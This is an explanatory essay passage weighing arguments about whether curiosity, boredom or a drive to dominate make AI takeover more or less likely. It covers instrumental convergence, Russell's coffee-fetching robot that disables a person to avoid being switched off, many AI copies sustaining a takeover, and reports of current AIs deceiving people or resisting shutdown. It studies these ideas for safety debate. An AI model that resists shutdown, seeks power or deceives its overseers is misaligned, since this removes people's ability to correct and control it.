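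On this account, a language model could have both human-like curiosity and human-like kindness, but only because it copied both from the same people. Neither would cause the other, and further training could weaken one and leave the other intact. Byrnes expects kindness to weaken this way as developers rely more on reinforcement learning that rewards success at difficult tasks by whatever means work.

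Byrnes is more worried about a future kind of AI that learns everything from rewards, without imitation. Suppose it watches a man queue for ice cream. It learns that queuing leads to ice cream, which is useful if it already wants ice cream. It does not learn to wait its turn out of fairness, or to care whether the man gets any. Such an AI could have a strong curiosity drive and learn a great deal about people without caring about them.

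A human-like drive might not last. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest in the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* that an AI that starts with curiosity may replace it with a more efficient calculation. An AI that starts without curiosity would have no reason to add it, just as a driver has no reason to take a pill that makes opening car doors delightful. The driver already opens car doors when it is useful, and enjoying it too much might make the driver worse at getting the shopping done.

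The argument about replacement is hard to reconcile with another of their claims, that an AI will generally protect whatever it values. An AI that valued discovery for its own sake would see giving up its curiosity as a real loss, even if the calculation that replaced it found more useful facts. Replacement is likely only if the AI treats its curiosity as a tool, or as an impulse it would rather not have. How the AI regards its curiosity would depend on its training, so competence alone doesn't determine whether the drive would survive.

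### Safety without human-like motives

If an AI can be competent without having human values, its motives could be very strange. Carlsmith argues in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* that this would not necessarily be disastrous. He accepts that if a superintelligence optimised the world as hard as it could for slightly wrong values, the result might be almost worthless. But he thinks developers should aim for AIs that follow instructions safely, rather than AIs that people could trust to run the universe without correction.

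The motives that matter most for this purpose are those that make an AI reject opportunities to go rogue. They apply to actions, such as deceiving its developers or copying itself to another server. They only have to work in the dangerous situations the AI meets, and they don't have to resemble a human conscience. Carlsmith compares such an AI to an image classifier, which makes mistakes no person would make but can still be reliable enough to use.

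The reply weakens the argument that strange drives lead to catastrophe. It offers less reassurance that developers could know the refusals were reliable, since strange motives make it harder to predict what an AI will do in a new situation. An AI might also find a way to seize power that its prohibitions did not cover. Carlsmith himself calls it extremely dangerous to rely on smarter-than-human AIs with alien drives to turn down chances to gain power.

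He also points out that when current AIs have deceived people or resisted shutdown, they have mostly done so for reasons people can understand, such as finishing a task or staying helpful. Human-like motives can therefore also lead to dangerous behaviour. We would learn little about whether an AI was safe by finding out whether its curiosity resembles ours.

### Could an AI get tired of taking over?

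A drive for novelty could make an AI better at finding ways to take over but worse at sticking to that goal. If an AI had a 3 per cent chance each month of losing interest in taking over, it would have only a 16 per cent chance of still wanting to after five years, so a takeover that needed that long would be unlikely.

The physicist David Deutsch holds that real creativity includes the ability to revise one's own goals, which gives a reason to doubt that a creative AI would keep one goal. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist criticises the assumption, common in discussions of AI risk, that an advanced AI will have a single goal that its own thinking can never change. People do not seem to work this way. A student who enters medicine to please her parents may discover that she loves statistics, and she can use the same intelligence that helped her pass anatomy to reconsider her reasons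 for studying medicine.

If every mind capable of open-ended work has drives such as boredom and curiosity, an AI that planned to cover the Earth in factories might abandon the plan after reflecting on it. That would be a problem for Yudkowsky and Soares, who expect a superintelligence to pursue its goals relentlessly. It is less of a problem for Carlsmith, who does not assume that a planning system's objectives are simple, long-term or constant.

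MIRI gives the chess program Stockfish as an example of a system that pursues a fixed goal by varying its plans. Stockfish plays to win whatever its opponent does, but it changes its plans immediately when the opponent blocks them, and it finds moves that surprise experts. At least in chess, a system can be inventive about how to reach a goal without being flexible about the goal itself. The example is limited because chess has fixed rules and an exact definition of winning. An AI with a vaguer goal, such as making its company successful, would have to keep interpreting the goal, and its interpretation could drift.

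An agent that plans ahead also has a reason to prevent such drift, because it can predict that a future version of itself with different desires will not bring about what it wants now. The philosopher Gallow doubts many claims about what AIs would pursue by default, but according to *The Veto Variable* (2026), even he finds a bias towards preserving one's desires.

An AI that expected to lose interest before finishing a takeover could also write a program that never got bored and put it in charge of the tedious parts. Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar point about laziness in the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, where they argue that a person who hates work seems harmless until they get the chance to create a tireless servant to do it all.

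Boredom is also less likely to prevent a takeover when there are many copies of the AI. If there are 20 copies of the AI in the example, and whether each one loses interest is independent of the others, the chance that at least one still wants to take over after five years is 97 per cent. One remaining copy might not be enough, and copies of the same model might all lose interest at about the same time. But boredom can be relied on for protection only if it affects every copy that matters.

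Changing goals would not necessarily make an AI less interested in power. Someone who does not know what they will want in ten years has a good reason to save money, because money is useful for almost anything. An AI that expected its interests to change could want computers and influence for the same reason. *The Veto Variable* reports that Gallow's analysis also finds a bias towards choices that leave more options open later.

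People get bored and change their minds, yet some have pursued power for decades and seized whole countries, perhaps because a struggle for power rarely bores the person winning it. Deutsch and nostalgebraist give good reasons not to assume that goals are fixed, but a mind that can revise its goals may still keep a dangerous one long enough to act on it.

### No drive to dominate

The AI researcher Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador doubt that an AI would want power. In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019), they argue that people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate because the two went together in our evolution. Intelligence helped our ancestors gain status, and status helped them have children. AI has not gone through natural selection, so in their view it has no need for a survival instinct or the urge to dominate that follows from it.

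LeCun and Zador conclude that the desire to dominate has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence. They support this with examples from other intelligent animals. Female Asian elephants live in close groups without clear hierarchies, while males, who compete for mates, often fight for dominance. Orangutans live mostly alone, and the females don't seek dominance.

The examples are good evidence that an intelligent creature can lack a drive to dominate. People who worry about AI takeover had already accepted this. *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* (2014) says there is no reason to expect AI to have human motives such as a lust for power, but that more resources would help with nearly any goal. This is *instrumental convergence*, the idea that agents with very different final goals will tend to seek some of the same means, such as money, computing power and their own survival.

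When LeCun repeated his orangutan example in an interview, Perrigo, in *Scrutinizing Meta's Top AI Scientist*, replied that this was why humans were the dominant species and orangutans were not. The fate of orangutans also illustrates instrumental convergence. Companies that want to sell palm oil have enough reason to clear the forests where orangutans live and plant oil palms, even if the people who run these companies have no urge to dominate apes.

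LeCun and Zador's argument has the same form as Taylor's about boredom. They say that people seek power because they have a drive to dominate, so an AI without that drive won't seek power. But an agent without the relevant drive could still explore or seek power if it calculated that doing so would serve some other goal. Anyone who accepts this about exploration should also accept it about seeking power.

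An AI could have a reason to disable people without having human-like drives. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gave an example in a public debate with Yann LeCun. A robot gets a reward only for fetching coffee, and a person might switch it off on the way. If the robot can press a button that disables the person, pressing it is the best way to secure the reward. The robot needs no hatred or survival instinct to reach that conclusion.

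Whether the robot presses the button depends on the rest of its objective and on how likely the person is to switch it off. Suppose the coffee is worth 1 point and there is a 1 per cent chance that the person will switch the robot off. Pressing the button raises the robot's expected reward from 0.99 to 1, a gain of 0.01. If the objective also deducts 0.5 points for harming someone, the robot leaves the person alone. But if the person is 90 per cent likely to switch it off, pressing the button gains 0.9 points, which is more than the penalty, so the robot presses it.

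LeCun replied that developers would have to be very stupid not to include such penalties, and that they could correct the objective when problems appeared. Russell answered that people already give powerful systems the wrong objectives, citing social media companies that set their software to maximise clicks. LeCun is right that a drive for power doesn't follow from intelligence. His case for safety therefore depends on whether developers can get the objective right, which is the problem of alignment.

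Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, makes a stronger objection to the argument from instrumental convergence. He separates three claims that people often treat as one:

- Power would help an agent to achieve many different goals.
- Many intelligent agents would therefore pursue power.
- They would pursue it so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control.

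Thorstad notes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Anyone arguing that an AI would attempt a takeover therefore has to show that it wouldn't care about such things, or wouldn't care enough to hold back. He thinks neither the usual informal arguments nor the mathematical theorems about power-seeking show this.

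One of Thorstad's examples is less convincing. He asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to cure cancer faster, and it refused for the right moral reasons. This is good evidence that the model understands what people want, but weaker evidence of what a more powerful AI would do. As MIRI points out, an AI can answer an ethics test correctly without having human values.

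Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for many goals, but thinks it may not predict much, because we can't always tell which of an agent's options gives it more power without knowing its goals. He thinks the claim predicts more about agents that have a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. If he is right, the lack of a drive to dominate is more reassuring for a weak AI than for one that could take over.

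### Leaving curiosity out

If curiosity made AI more dangerous, developers could try to build AI without it. This might work for an agent that learned only from rewards and had no other way to explore, such as the Atari-playing agents that could hardly leave the first room. Removing curiosity would be a poor safeguard against a modern language model, which has already read about other ways to explore and could learn a substitute for curiosity, as Taylor concedes.

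Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that developers could make AI safely lazy, and their reasons mostly apply here too. An AI that gave up on finding new methods would be less useful, so companies would lose money by making one. Developers could penalise an AI in training for exploring too much, but *If Anyone Builds It* predicts that a similar penalty for working too hard would produce only a "surface patch". The patch would fail once developers pushed the AI to do something as difficult as curing cancer, because that work requires the ability the patch was meant to suppress.

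That prediction concerns superintelligence, and nobody has tested it. For weaker systems, a limit on exploration could still be worthwhile. A company could forbid an agent that handles its payments from trying any procedure that a person hasn't approved. The agent would be less inventive, but handling payments seldom requires inventiveness. Because the rule restricts what the agent may do, it works equally well whether or not the agent is curious.

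There is a better case for leaving out a curiosity drive while keeping the ability to explore. A drive like the one that led Burda and colleagues' Atari agent to jump over skulls might lead an agent in a computer network to open confidential files unrelated to its job.

### Putting curiosity in

Adding a drive for novelty gives an AI a goal of its own, which can conflict with its instructions. Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman argued in 2020 that open-ended AI search poses distinctive safety problems, because developers want both to be surprised by the AI and to control it. Elpidorou has warned that a bored superintelligence could be dangerous. Boredom raises a related problem, because an AI that finds its work unpleasant has a reason to do something else.

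Curiosity also has no natural stopping point. LeCun observed in the debate with Russell that a robot has no further reason to protect itself once it has delivered the coffee. An AI that wanted to discover new things would never finish. It could always use another telescope or data centre, and being switched off would end its discoveries. A strong and permanent drive for novelty could therefore create the incentives to seek power that instrumental convergence describes, even in an AI whose assigned tasks were small and short.

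The risk would be smaller if the drive were weak, or if it faded after training, as Byrnes suggests. Developers can also put the preference for novelty in the search process around a model, as they did with Go-Explore and the Darwin Gödel Machine. People can read the rules of that process and switch them off, which is much harder to do with a drive inside a neural network. But the search could still produce a dangerous program that nobody expected, so someone would have to check what it found.

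### Threats that need no self-driven agent

Some routes to disaster do not require an AI to have goals of its own. A small group of people could use obedient AI systems to seize power, for example by replacing the soldiers and officials who might otherwise refuse to take part. The people would supply the ambition, notice when a plan had stopped working, and tell the systems to try another, so even an AI that stalled without human guidance could be very useful to them. Making AI follow instructions safely, as Carlsmith recommends, would not prevent this unless the AI also refused to help with a coup.

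People could also lose influence gradually, without anyone planning it. Carlsmith describes how a company might automate its chief executive with several separate systems. One would generate plans, another predict their effect on earnings, a third judge whether people would consider them legal and ethical, and a fourth divide the chosen plan into tasks. Together they would do the work of an executive trying to make the company succeed, though no single system would have that goal.

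People could check the plans at each stage, but Carlsmith expects pressure to remove these human checks as the systems become faster and better and the people slow them down. If enough companies and governments gave in to that pressure, most important decisions could end up outside human control without any AI having seized it. This process would not depend on whether the individual systems could get bored, because a company whose software kept repeating a failed strategy would lose customers to competitors, whose software would take over the work.
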